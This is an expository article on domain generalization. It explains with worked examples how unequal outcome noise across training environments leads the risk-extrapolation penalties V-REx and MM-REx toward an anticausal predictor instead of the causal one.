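# Unequal outcome noise across environments and penalties that equalize risk

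## Environments, noise and the causal predictor

Unequal outcome noise means that an outcome scatters more widely around the value predicted from its causes in some data sources than in others. It matters for methods in statistics and machine learning that train on several data sources and aim to find a predictor that also works in new ones. Some of these methods penalize a predictor whose average loss differs between sources. When the outcome is harder to predict in one source than in another, that penalty can make the predictor work less well in new sources.

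Such a source is usually called an environment. Each environment has its own joint distribution of the inputs X and the outcome Y, and the learner knows which environment each data point came from. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives two examples. In data from ten countries, each country is an environment, and in economic data over time, each block of consecutive time points is one. The observed environments are a small part of a larger collection, which includes other countries or future years, and the predictor has to work there too.

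The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there. Under squared loss this is R_e(f) = E_e[(Y − f(X))²], the mean squared error f would have on unlimited data from e. The default way to train is to pool the data from all environments and pick the predictor with the lowest average loss. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM), or "pooled training" here.

The literature uses structural equations to describe what can change between environments. Each variable has one equation, which computes it from its direct causes and its own noise term. The noise terms are independent of each other. An intervention replaces some of the equations or the distributions of some noise terms, and leaves the rest unchanged. Different interventions on the same system give different environments.

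### The running example

Three equations are enough to show everything that follows:

```
X1 = N1
Y  = X1 + N_Y
X2 = Y + N2
```

X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. The noise terms are normal with mean zero. N1 and N2 have variance 1 in both environments. N_Y, the part of Y that X1 does not determine, has variance 1 in environment A and variance 4 in environment B, which is the only difference between them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) begins with nearly the same chain, but there the noise of X1 changes together with the noise of Y.

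Take predictors of the form aX1 + bX2. Substituting the equations gives the prediction error

```
Y − aX1 − bX2 = (1 − a − b)N1 + (1 − b)N_Y − bN2
```

and since the three noise terms are independent, their variances add up:

```
R_e(a, b) = (1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² σ_Y,e² + b²
```

where σ_Y,e² is the variance of N_Y in environment e. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), the paper that introduced the risk penalties at issue, contains the same calculation with general coefficients.

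The causal predictor uses the true mechanism to predict Y from its direct causes, which here means (a, b) = (1, 0). Its error is N_Y, so its risk is the noise variance, which is 1 in A and 4 in B.

No other use of X1 improves on this. For any function f, linear or not,

```
E_e[(Y − f(X1))²] = E_e[(X1 − f(X1))²] + σ_Y,e²
```

because N_Y has mean zero and is independent of X1, which makes the cross term vanish. The first term on the right is smallest, at zero, when f(X1) = X1. This is a case of a general fact that Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023) state in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*: under squared loss no function of the inputs has a lower risk than the conditional mean of Y given those inputs. The lowest risk that any function of a given set of inputs can reach in an environment is the irreducible risk there. For X1 alone it is 1 in A and 4 in B, and more data or a bigger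 model won't lower it.

Adding X2 to the inputs lowers the irreducible risk. The difference X2 − X1 equals N_Y + N2, so it is a noisy measurement of N_Y, the part of Y that X1 leaves unexplained. The best predictor adds a fraction σ_Y,e²/(σ_Y,e² + 1) of this difference to X1. The fraction is 1/2 in A and 4/5 in B, because N_Y accounts for more of the variance of X2 − X1 in B. The irreducible risks fall to the same values, 1/2 in A and 4/5 in B.

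Pooled training on equal amounts of data from A and B minimizes the average of the two risks, which has the same form as a single risk with noise variance (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The fraction is then 2.5/3.5 = 5/7, and the pooled predictor is (a, b) = (2/7, 5/7). Its risks are

- in A: (2/7)² · 1 + (5/7)² = 29/49, about 0.59
- in B: (2/7)² · 4 + (5/7)² = 41/49, about 0.84

Both are far below the causal predictor's 1 and 4. Anyone who compared the two predictors on fresh data from A and B would choose the pooled one.

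Changing the proportions of the mix does not bring the fitted predictor much closer to the causal one. If B supplies a share p of the data, the average noise variance is 1 + 3p, and the weight on X2 lies between 1/2 and 4/5. Minimizing the larger of the two training risks does not help either. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, this amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the risks. In the running example, it gives the best predictor for B alone, with weight 4/5 on X2.

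### What goes wrong when an effect changes

Now suppose that at test time the relation between Y and X2 has flipped, so that X2 = −Y + N2, with N_Y back at variance 1. The equation for Y is the one from environment A. The prediction error becomes (1 − a + b)N1 + (1 + b)N_Y − bN2, and for the pooled predictor the risk is

```
(10/7)² + (12/7)² + (5/7)² = 269/49 ≈ 5.5
```

The causal predictor gives X2 no weight, and its risk stays at 1. Always predicting zero would give a risk of 2, and after the flip the pooled predictor does much worse than that.

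The table lists these numbers and those of the anticausal predictor, which inverts the relation between Y and one of its effects, X2. Since X2 = Y + N2 in training, this predictor takes X2 as its prediction of Y, and its error is −N2. Least squares on X2 alone would shrink the prediction to 2/3 of X2 in A and 5/6 of X2 in B, because part of the variation in X2 comes from N2.

| Predictor | (a, b) | Risk in A | Risk in B | Risk after the flip |
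|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | (1, 0) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Pooled | (2/7, 5/7) | 0.59 | 0.84 | 5.49 |
| Best in A | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.50 | 1.25 | 3.50 |
| Best in B | (1/5, 4/5) | 0.68 | 0.80 | 6.44 |
| Anticausal | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Always zero | (0, 0) | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Predicting a cause from its effects can work well, and *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) points out that it is widespread in machine learning. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces an image, and a digit classifier infers the intention from the image. This works well as long as handwriting stays the same. But the best rule for predicting Y from an effect depends on both the distribution of Y and the mechanism that produces the effect, so a change in either can make the rule less accurate. In the running example without the flip, X2 follows the same equation in A and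 B, but its best weight still changes from 1/2 to 4/5.

The reason to prefer the causal predictor is therefore its risk in the worst environment. If X2 can follow any equation, the risk of every predictor with b ≠ 0 is unbounded across environments. Fan and colleagues prove a version of this result for linear models in which the coefficients on the important variables stay fixed, while the noise variance and the size of the inputs stay below a common upper bound. The true coefficients then have the lowest worst-case risk, which equals that bound. However, someone who expects future data to resemble a mixture of A and B has no reason to accept a risk of 4 when a predictor with a risk of 0.84 is available.

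### Four kinds of noise

"Noise" and "heteroskedastic" have several meanings in this literature, and it is easy to read a result about one as a result about another.

In statistics textbooks, heteroskedastic means that the variance of Y changes with the input x within a single population. Food spending is a common example, because poor households all spend little, while rich households spend anything from little to a lot. The running example is not heteroskedastic in this sense, because the variance of Y given X1 = x is 1 at every x in A and 4 at every x in B. Input-dependent noise can still make the causal predictor's risk differ between environments, even when the distribution of Y given X1 is the same in both. If the variance of Y given X1 = x were x² in every environment, the causal predictor would have risk 1 where X1 has variance 1 and risk 4 where X1 has variance 4.

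Outcome noise is unequal when σ_Y,e² differs between environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* calls this domain-heteroskedasticity, to distinguish it from heteroskedasticity in the textbook sense. A difference in the total variance of Y does not establish it. In the running example, Y has variance 2 in A and 5 in B, but it would also have variance 5 in B if N_Y stayed at variance 1 and the cause X1 varied more. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) gives a real example from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies clearly more in the interventional data than in the observational data, but the difference is no longer significant after conditioning on the activity of a second gene, YPL273W.

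The variance of N2, which is the noise in the effects of Y, could differ between environments while N_Y stayed the same. The causal predictor's risk would not change, because N2 enters the risk only through b, the weight on X2, which is zero for the causal predictor. The risk of every predictor that puts weight on X2 would change.

Measurement noise in the inputs, unlike noise in Y, changes the best slope for predicting Y. When X1 is recorded without error, the best slope is 1 in both A and B. If the data instead contain X1 + M, where M is an independent recording error with variance 1, the best slope drops to 1/2, and it changes whenever the variance of M does.

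Hospitals whose instruments differ in precision have unequal outcome noise when the outcome is a reported test result. In *Analytical Imprecision and Reference Change Values for Longitudinal Monitoring*, Ridzuan, Zamre and colleagues (2026) followed 32 analysers of the same model in 29 Malaysian primary-care laboratories for 22 months. They measured the scatter of repeated measurements of control material as a percentage of the mean. For creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, at the lower of two concentrations, the median scatter was 3.52% and the 90th percentile was 6.14%, which is a threefold difference in variance. A patient's own creatinine also fluctuates by about 4.4%, and this fluctuation is part of the outcome noise if the inputs do not account for it. Adding its variance to both reduces the ratio to about 1.8. The fourfold gap in the running example is larger than either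 ratio, but these analysers were the same model and followed a common protocol, and a mixed set of instruments could plausibly differ by more.

Such a case has the structure of the running example only if X2 depends on the reported value, because in that example N_Y affects X2. A drug dose does when a doctor sets it after reading the lab report. A symptom of the kidney disease depends instead on the patient's true creatinine level, so it carries no information about the analyser's error. If all the inputs are like this symptom, an imprecise analyser raises the risk of every predictor by the same amount.

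A second case needs no instruments. House prices might respond to interest rates by the same rule in a calm decade and in a crisis, but deviate from it much more in the crisis.

### Same distribution or same mean

Methods that learn from several environments assume that some part of the relationship between Y and its causes stays fixed. The stronger form of this assumption is that the whole conditional distribution of Y given its direct causes is the same in every environment. In the linear model of Peters and colleagues, Y is a fixed linear function of the causal inputs plus an error that is independent of them and has the same distribution everywhere. They show that this holds when the environments come from interventions on any variables other than Y. The stronger assumption is still standard. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) calls it modularity and requires both the function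 that produces Y and the distribution of its noise to be the same in all environments.

The weaker condition requires only that the conditional mean, E_e[Y | direct causes], be the same function in every environment, but the scatter around it may change. Fan and colleagues build their linear model on this condition. Arjovsky and colleagues also adopt it, and count a change to the system as legitimate if the causal graph stays acyclic, the mean of Y given its causes stays the same, and the variance stays within a finite range. Schölkopf and colleagues had earlier treated the case where the function from cause to effect is fixed and the noise differs between two data sets. They proposed fitting one function to both and requiring the residuals to be independent of the input within each data set separately.

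In the running example, Y given X1 = x is normal with mean x in both environments, but its variance is 1 in A and 4 in B. The example therefore satisfies the weaker condition, that the conditional mean is the same in both environments, but not the stronger condition, that the whole conditional distribution is the same.

Arjovsky and colleagues justify the weaker demand by arguing that noise levels vary in real problems and that this variation does not change the optimal prediction rule. The second claim holds for squared loss when the predictor uses only the causes. It fails when X2 is also an input, or when the goal is to predict the 95th percentile of Y, which is x + 1.64 in A and x + 3.29 in B. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges in an appendix that its method assumes the stronger version, and argues that ruling out interventions on Y is not overly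 restrictive. That may be fair for deliberate experiments, where the experimenter chooses what to disturb, but it is harder to accept when the outcome has to be measured. Nobody in the Malaysian laboratories intervened on creatinine, yet the variance of the readings still differed between analysers.

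## What V-REx and MM-REx reward, and why their guarantees need equal noise

Risk extrapolation (REx) aims for risk that is low in the training environments and similar across them. These aims can conflict, because a predictor's risks also become more similar when it gets worse in the environment where it did best. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proposes two objectives that balance the aims differently. Each combines a predictor's risks R_1, …, R_m in the m training environments into one number, which training minimizes.

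### The two objectives

V-REx adds a multiple of the variance of the risks to their sum:

```
V-REx = R_1 + … + R_m + β · Var(R_1, …, R_m)
```

Here Var is the average squared distance of the risks from their mean, and the user chooses β ≥ 0. At β = 0, the objective is the sum of the risks, which is equivalent to pooled training with equal amounts of data from each environment. With two environments, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the risks.

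MM-REx takes a weighted sum of the risks, with the weights that make the sum largest:

```
MM-REx = max  Σ λ_e R_e    over weights with  Σ λ_e = 1  and  λ_e ≥ λ_min
```

If λ_min = 0, the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so the maximum is the largest training risk, which is the objective of group distributionally robust optimization. MM-REx also allows λ_min to be negative.

The maximum has a closed form. Start by giving every environment the smallest permitted weight, λ_min. The weights then add up to mλ_min, which leaves 1 − mλ_min to distribute freely. The sum is linear in the weights, so it is largest when all of the remainder goes to the environment with the largest risk:

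```
MM-REx = (1 − mλ_min) · max R_e + λ_min · Σ R_e
```

With k = −λ_min, the same expression becomes

```
MM-REx = max R_e + k · Σ (max R − R_e)
```

so the objective is the largest risk plus k times the total amount by which the other risks fall short of it. For two environments, that is the larger risk plus k times the gap. At k = 1, for example, the worse environment has weight 2 and the better one has weight −1.

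A negative weight on an environment's risk means that training pushes that risk up. For any k > 0, MM-REx gives a negative weight to every environment except the worst. In V-REx, the gradient of R_e has weight 1 + (2β/m)(R_e − mean), which is negative only when R_e is more than m/(2β) below the mean. V-REx also changes smoothly as the risks become equal, while MM-REx has a kink at that point. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* suggests that this smoothness is why V-REx worked better in its experiments.

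As k and β go to infinity, both penalties force the risks to be exactly equal. Suppose the largest gap between two risks is ε > 0. The MM-REx objective is then at least max R_e + kε, which goes to infinity with k. For V-REx, at least one of the two risks must lie ε/2 or more from the mean, so the variance is at least ε²/(4m), and the objective goes to infinity with β. The penalty is zero when the risks are equal, so in the limit the predictor with the lowest risk among those with exactly equal risks minimizes both objectives. The theorems about REx concern this predictor.

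### Why equal risks should remove a spurious feature

A spurious feature is an input whose relation to Y changes between environments. A predictor that relies on it has lower risk where the relation is stronger. If the remaining inputs predict Y equally well in every environment, dropping the spurious feature makes the risks equal.

The standard demonstration is Colored MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits that Arjovsky and colleagues colored red or green. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Color gives the right label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. Shape gives the right label 75% of the time in all three. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, pooled training reached 17.1% accuracy in the test environment and V-REx reached 68.7%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on gray images.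 This success depends on the settings, however. In the same paper's DomainBed experiments, where settings were chosen on held-out data from the training environments, V-REx averaged 52.1% on Colored MNIST and pooled training averaged 52.0%.

A variant of the running example shows how the penalty works. Keep environment A, and replace B with an environment C in which N_Y has variance 1, as in A, but N2 has variance 4. Only the noise in the effect X2 now differs. If v stands for the variance of N2, the risk is

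```
R_v(a, b) = (1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + b² v
```

and the gap between C and A is 3b². Equal risks therefore force b = 0, which removes X2. What remains is (1 − a)² + 1, and this is smallest at a = 1, the causal predictor.

Pooled training on A and C gives (a, b) = (5/7, 2/7), with risks of 0.59 and 0.84. The pooled predictor had the same two risks in A and B, where outcome noise caused the gap. A penalty that depends only on the risks therefore has the same value in both cases, even though different noise terms cause the gap.

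With a finite penalty, some weight stays on X2. In the variant, MM-REx gives b = 1/(5 + 3k), while the V-REx solution satisfies 14b + 9βb³ = 4. In both cases a = 1 − b.

| k in MM-REx | b | β in V-REx | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.286 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 10 | 0.219 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 100 | 0.133 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 1,000 | 0.070 |

V-REx approaches the causal predictor slowly because its penalty squares the gap. The gap is proportional to b², so the penalty is proportional to b⁴ and almost flat near b = 0. Once the penalties are large, halving b requires increasing k by a factor of about two, but β by a factor of about eight.

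In this variant, MM-REx extrapolates to an environment where the effect is noisier than any in the training data. At k = 1 the objective is 2R_C − R_A. Since the risk is linear in v, this equals the risk in an environment where N2 has variance 2·4 − 1 = 7. A larger k corresponds to an even higher variance. Some combinations of weights don't correspond to a possible environment, such as the opposite one, 2R_A − R_C, which would need a variance of −2.

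The risks must be low as well as equal, because every predictor (a, 0) has equal risks in A and C, including the one that always predicts zero. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this matters with an experiment on Colored MNIST. They trained networks to have nearly equal risks at a level that they raised from 0.5 to 5,000 during training. The best accuracy was almost the same whether or not shape carried any information about the label, so the networks had learned to ignore shape. One network predicted the label from color, and another predicted the opposite of what color indicated. Both rules are spurious, yet each network had nearly equal risks across environments.

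The environments also have to disturb the effects of Y. If only the variance of N1 differs, equal risks require a + b = 1. The causal predictor satisfies this, but with all other variances at 1, so does (1/2, 1/2), and its risk is 1/2 instead of 1. Such data can't show that X2 is unstable. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyzes this graph one noise term at a time, and for this case says that the causal predictor has the lowest risk of all equal-risk predictors whenever N_Y has a smaller variance than N2. That can't be right under squared loss, because the risk on the line a + b = 1 is smallest at b = σ_Y²/(σ_Y² + σ_2²), where σ_2² is the variance of N2, and this is zero only if Y has no noise.

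### The two theorems and the step that needs equal noise

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves two theorems about when the limiting choice is the causal predictor. Both assume that the inputs include all direct causes of Y, that environments differ only through interventions on the inputs, and that the data are homoskedastic in a sense explained below. Peters and colleagues had required the whole distribution of prediction errors to match across environments. In these theorems, only the risk, a single number per environment, has to match.

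Theorem 1 covers linear structural equations with normal noise and squared loss. If the environments include, for each input X_j, three interventions that fix it at different values, the linear predictor chosen in the limit has exactly the causal coefficients.

The proof starts from the prediction error. Let α_i be the difference between the true coefficient of X_i in the equation for Y and the predictor's coefficient, and let ε be the noise in Y. The error is then Σ α_i X_i + ε. Suppose that some of these differences are not zero. Among the inputs concerned, pick an X_j that is not a cause, direct or indirect, of any of the others. Fixing X_j at x leaves the other terms of the error unchanged. Call their sum, including ε, S. The risk is

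```
E[(α_j x + S)²] = α_j² x² + 2 α_j E[S] x + E[S²]
```

This is a parabola in x, which takes any given value at most twice, so three different values of x can't all give the same risk. This contradicts the assumption of equal risks, so every α_i must be zero.

The proof needs equal noise because E[S²] contains the variance of ε. When the proof sets two risks equal and rearranges them into a quadratic equation in x, this term cancels only if the outcome noise is the same in both environments. Otherwise each environment has its own constant, and three points no longer have to lie on one parabola.

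In the running example, suppose three environments fix X2 at x = 0, 1 and 2. A predictor (1, b) has risk σ_Y,e² + b²x², so with equal noise the risks match only at b = 0. Now let N_Y have variance 5, 4 and 1 in the three environments. The causal predictor (1, 0) then has risks 5, 4 and 1, while (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have risk 5 everywhere. Requiring exactly equal risks rules out the causal predictor and puts weight on X2, even though X2 is constant in each environment and carries no information about Y.

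Theorem 2 drops the restriction to linear models. The predictor outputs a probability distribution for Y at each input x, and the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, such as logarithmic loss, whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted distribution is the true one. The environments are all possible interventions on the inputs. The limiting choice then predicts, at every x, the distribution that the causal mechanism gives to Y.

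The proof first shows that the causal mechanism has the same risk in every environment. Because the mechanism is fixed, its expected loss at a given x doesn't depend on the environment. Environments can still differ in how often each x occurs, but the homoskedasticity assumption makes the expected loss the same at every x, so these differences don't affect the risk. The proof then considers any other predictor g, which must differ from the mechanism at some x. The intervention that fixes the inputs at that x is one of the environments, and g has a higher risk there than the mechanism. If g has equal risks, it has this higher risk in every environment, so it can't be the limiting choice. The proof needs infinitely many environments, and the paper offers the theorem only as insight into the principle.

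The first half fails when the outcome noise is unequal, because the distribution of Y given X1 then differs between A and B and the predictor has no single distribution to recover. Predicting a normal distribution around X1 with one variance s² for both environments does not equalize the risks either. Under logarithmic loss, the gap is 3/(2s²), which is positive for every s and shrinks only as s grows and the prediction becomes less precise.

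The theorems exclude the running example because they assume that environments come from interventions on the inputs alone, with the mechanism for Y unchanged. The example does meet the textbook homoskedasticity condition, which the theorems' own condition generalizes. A footnote in the paper distinguishes the theorems' condition from domain-homoskedasticity, the sense in which Arjovsky and colleagues use "homoskedasticity".

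The theorems need both conditions. The modularity assumption of *What Environment Invariance Identifies* would not be enough, because it allows interventions on the causes of Y. When the noise depends on the input, such interventions can change the causal predictor's risk.

### Later theory keeps the assumption

A method that demands exactly equal risks will reject the causal predictor if its risks differ across environments, so no proof technique can remove the requirement that they be equal. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) calls this assumption necessary for any method that infers causality from the invariance of risks, and notes that methods built on an invariant conditional mean don't need it.

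Their own method treats environments as random draws, so each predictor has a distribution of risks. It minimizes a high quantile of that distribution, such as the level that the risk stays below in 90% of environments. If the risks are normally distributed, this quantile is their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation, and the multiple grows without limit as the quantile approaches 100%. In that limit, the method selects the same predictor as REx, the one with the lowest risk among those with equal risks across environments, provided that the model class contains such a predictor with finite risks.

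For linear models with squared loss, Eastwood and colleagues prove that this predictor is the causal one under two further conditions. The causal predictor must have equal risks, and no other linear predictor may have equal risks that are as low or lower. This is close to assuming the conclusion, so the second condition has to be checked for each kind of intervention. It holds for A and C but fails when only N1 changes. The theorem's advantage is that it doesn't require a particular type of intervention, whereas Theorem 1 of the REx paper requires three interventions on each input. Eastwood and colleagues also simulate the graph of the running example in 1,000 environments, where N_Y always has variance 2 and only the variance of N2 changes. As the quantile approached 100%, the coefficients approached (1, 0).

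*Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed theory of this kind. Its method, NegDRO, minimizes the largest weighted sum of the environments' risks, where the weights add up to 1 and each is at least −γ. For linear predictors and squared loss, this is MM-REx with λ_min = −γ. The paper's invariance principle requires Y to follow the same linear equation in every environment, with an error that has the same mean square, σ_Y², in each. The rest of the error distribution may differ between environments.

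In their model, each environment adds its own random perturbation to the inputs and leaves Y's noise alone. If d is the difference between a predictor's coefficients and the causal ones, the risk in environment e has the form

```
R_e = σ_Y² + (terms in d shared by all environments) + (quadratic term in d that depends on e)
```

Only the last term differs between environments, and it is zero when d = 0. If the outcome noise varied, the first term would differ too, and the causal predictor would no longer have equal risks. The shared terms would also differ, because noise in Y passes on to the variables Y causes.

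With equal noise in place, Wang and colleagues can prove a good deal:

- **Identification.** The causal coefficients are the only ones with equal risks if the perturbations in one group of environments, suitably averaged, are stronger in every direction than those in another group. Two environments can be enough, however many inputs there are.
- **Computation.** Negative weights make the objective nonconvex, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck far from the best solution. Under the identification condition it doesn't, because every stationary point lies close to the causal coefficients when γ and the sample are large.
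- **Hidden confounding.** An unmeasured variable may affect both Y and its causes, as long as it acts in the same way in every environment. Its influence then falls into the shared terms.

Even with equal outcome noise, the penalty can pick the wrong predictor if neither environment perturbs the inputs more strongly than the other in every direction. Suppose that N_Y has variance 1 in both environments, while N1 and N2 have variances 1 and 4 in one environment and 4 and 1 in the other. The predictor (1, 1/6) then has risk 5/6 in both, below the causal predictor's 1, so the penalty doesn't select the causal predictor. Wang and colleagues also treat the case where the environments perturb only the direct effects of Y, as with A and C. Several predictors can then have equal risks across environments, and the causal one has the lowest risk among them. This result requires assuming that there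 is no hidden confounding and that the perturbations of Y's effects are uncorrelated with those of the other inputs.

The guaranteed convergence rates are slower than those for ordinary regression. With sample size n, the bound on the estimation error shrinks like n^(−1/4) under the full condition and like n^(−1/8) when only effects are perturbed. The paper leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can reach the usual n^(−1/2).

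The benefit of assuming equal noise is clearest when NegDRO is compared with the estimator of Fan and colleagues, which requires only an invariant conditional mean and so tolerates unequal noise. That estimator searches over subsets of the inputs. It was the most accurate method with up to 20 inputs, but it hit a 30-minute time limit at 25. NegDRO stayed close to the causal coefficients with as many as 120. Y's noise had the same variance in every simulated environment, so the comparison doesn't show how NegDRO performs when the variance differs.

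Recent work still makes this assumption. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) studies the difference in risk between two environments, under a model of shifts that implies equal risk at the causal coefficients.

Risk variance penalization, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, does without any assumption about outcome noise, but it also offers no guarantee of finding the causal predictor. It replaces the variance in V-REx with the standard deviation and minimizes

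```
mean of the risks + λ · (standard deviation of the risks)
```

They choose λ by treating the m training environments as a random sample. With λ = 1.96/√m, the objective is an approximate 97.5% upper confidence bound on a fixed predictor's average risk over all environments. This interpretation doesn't require equal noise, but the normal approximation behind it is rough when m is 3, as in their experiments.

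For two environments, the method is exactly MM-REx with λ = 1 + 2k. The recommended λ is then about 1.39 (k ≈ 0.19), which leaves a weight of 0.18 on X2 in the variant with A and C. A larger λ would reduce that weight, but it would also penalize differences in risk more heavily, and the causal predictor has equal risks only when the outcome noise is equal across environments.

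## How unequal outcome noise leads to the anticausal predictor

N_Y is the only noise term whose variance differs between environments A and B, so a predictor has the same risk in both only if N_Y cancels out of its prediction error. X1 does not depend on N_Y, so a predictor can cancel N_Y only by using X2, the effect of Y. Equal risks therefore require the kind of predictor that the penalty is supposed to rule out.

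### Equal risks fix the weight on the effect

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* works this out in an appendix for general coefficients. Let w be the weight of X1 in the equation for Y, and v the weight of Y in the equation for X2:

```
X1 = N1
Y  = wX1 + N_Y
X2 = vY + N2
```

Substituting gives X2 = vwN1 + vN_Y + N2. The error of the predictor aX1 + bX2 and its risk are then

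```
aX1 + bX2 − Y = (a + w(bv − 1))N1 + (bv − 1)N_Y + bN2

R(a, b) = (a + w(bv − 1))² σ1² + (bv − 1)² σ_Y² + b² σ2²
```

Each variance is multiplied by one squared coefficient. If only one variance differs between environments, the risks are equal exactly when its coefficient is zero.

| Variance that differs | Equal risks require | Lowest-risk predictor that meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|
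| σ2² (noise in the effect) | b = 0 | wX1, the causal predictor |
| σ_Y² (outcome noise) | b = 1/v | X2/v, the anticausal predictor |
| σ1² (noise in the cause) | a = w(1 − bv) | the least-squares predictor from both inputs |

In the second row, setting b = 1/v gives a risk of a²σ1² + σ2²/v², which is smallest at a = 0. X2/v already contains all of wX1, so any weight on X1 would only add error. In the running example, w = v = 1, so the solution is (0, 1), with risk 1 in both A and B.

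The result is the same in the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, where the noise of X1 grows together with the noise of Y. The gap between the risks is a sum of two squares with positive coefficients, so it is zero only if both squares are zero, which again means b = 1/v and a = 0.

The anticausal predictor does fairly well in A and B because X2 is a good measurement of Y there. Suppose instead that X2 = 0.1Y + N2. Equal risks now require b = 10, and the predictor 10X2 has a risk of 100 in both environments, compared with 1 and 4 for the causal predictor. Strictly requiring equal risks selects the anticausal predictor even when it is worse than the causal one in both A and B, which happens whenever the coefficient v on Y is positive but below 1/2.

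Unequal outcome noise does no harm if no input depends on N_Y. With X1 as the only input, every predictor's risks in B and A differ by 3. The V-REx penalty is then constant, so training returns the causal predictor at every β.

### The path as the penalty grows

Nobody trains with an infinite penalty, so it matters where the predictor goes at finite strengths. In the running example the gap is

```
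R_B − R_A = 3(1 − b)²
```

This doesn't depend on a, so the optimal a minimizes (1 − a − b)², the term both risks share. Therefore a = 1 − b at every penalty strength, and only b remains to be found.

For MM-REx, B always has the larger risk, so the objective is (1 + k)R_B − kR_A, with k = −λ_min as before. As with A and C, this equals the risk in a single, noisier environment, here one where N_Y has variance 4(1 + k) − k = 4 + 3k. The best predictor in that environment has

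```
b = (4 + 3k)/(5 + 3k)
```

For V-REx, write u = 1 − b. The sum of the risks is 5u² + 2(1 − u)², and the variance of the two risks is 9u⁴/4. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

```
9βu³ + 14u − 4 = 0
```

The last column of the table gives the risk after the flip, where X2 = −Y + N2 and N_Y has variance 1.

| Penalty | Weight b on X2 | Risk in A | Risk in B | Risk after the flip |
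|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx, β = 0 (pooled) | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 5.49 |
| V-REx, β = 10 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 6.23 |
| V-REx, β = 100 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 7.24 |
| V-REx, β = 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 8.53 |
| MM-REx, k = 0 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 6.44 |
| MM-REx, k = 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 7.34 |
| MM-REx, k = 10 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 8.60 |
| Limit of both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Both paths start well away from the causal value b = 0 and move further from it. After the flip, no value of β improves on pooled training, and the limit has a risk of 9, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. Starting training at the causal predictor wouldn't help, because the V-REx objective is convex here and has no second minimum for training to converge to.

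The gap closes mostly because the risk in A rises from 0.59 to 1. The risk in B changes less, falling from 0.84 to 0.80 and then rising to 1.

In environment C, N2 had variance 4 and N_Y had variance 1. Training on A and C, the successful case, gives the same formulas as training on A and B, but with b and 1 − b exchanged. At β = 100, the weight on X2 is 0.13 for A and C and 0.87 for A and B. Both pairs of environments also give the same two training risks at every β and every k, so no one could tell from these risks alone whether the predictor was approaching the causal solution or the anticausal one.

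MM-REx can converge to the anticausal coefficients as fast as to the causal ones. Wang and colleagues illustrate NegDRO, their version of MM-REx, with the same three equations, but they keep the variance of N_Y at 1 and let N1 and N2 change. They prove that, under their conditions, the distance to the causal coefficients shrinks at least as fast as 1/(1 + km), where m is the number of environments. If N1 and N2 have variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, the distance to (1, 0) is exactly √2/(5 + 3k). In A and B, the distance to (0, 1) is also √2/(5 + 3k).

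This gradual approach is typical of penalties that grow with the square of a coefficient. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, study a coefficient that is the product of two trained parameters. A penalty on the square of the product shrinks the coefficient steadily but doesn't remove it at any finite strength, whereas a penalty on one of the two parameters can remove it. They want such penalties to shrink shortcuts and leave stable features alone, and they measure how sensitive each feature is to the environment. In A and B, the sensitive quantity is 1 − b, the weight on the cause. They caution that associations in a finite number of training environments don't determine these sensitivities uniquely, and that recovering them requires structural or causal assumptions.

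### A correct answer to a different question

The anticausal predictor is reasonable if future environments will differ from A and B only in the variance of N_Y. The risk of any predictor with b ≠ 1 then grows without bound as that variance increases, while the risk of (0, 1) stays at 1. At k = 1, MM-REx accounts for an environment where N_Y has variance 7, in which the causal predictor would have a risk of 7.

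This is close to what REx is meant to do. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* assumes that the differences between environments at test time resemble those in training but may be larger. A and B differ in their outcome noise, and extrapolating that difference leads to the anticausal predictor. In the same paper, REx is also meant to recover the causal mechanism. The two aims agree when the training environments disturb only the effect, as A and C do, but they conflict in A and B.

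*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* explicitly separates the two aims. Its method minimizes the average risk over two environments plus a multiple of a term built from the difference between their risks. The paper proves, without any causal assumption, that this objective equals the worst-case risk over a set of environments defined by how far the second moments of the data may shift.

In one of its examples, X1 causes Y, Y causes X2, and a hidden variable affects both X1 and Y. The second environment shifts all three observed variables, so both the mean and the variance of Y's noise change. The causal coefficients are (1, 0), but the estimates approach (0.44, −0.92). The paper treats this as the robust answer, not as an estimation failure. In A and B, the same method gives b = (5 + 3γ)/(7 + 3γ), where γ is now its penalty strength, and the coefficients again approach (0, 1) as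 γ grows.

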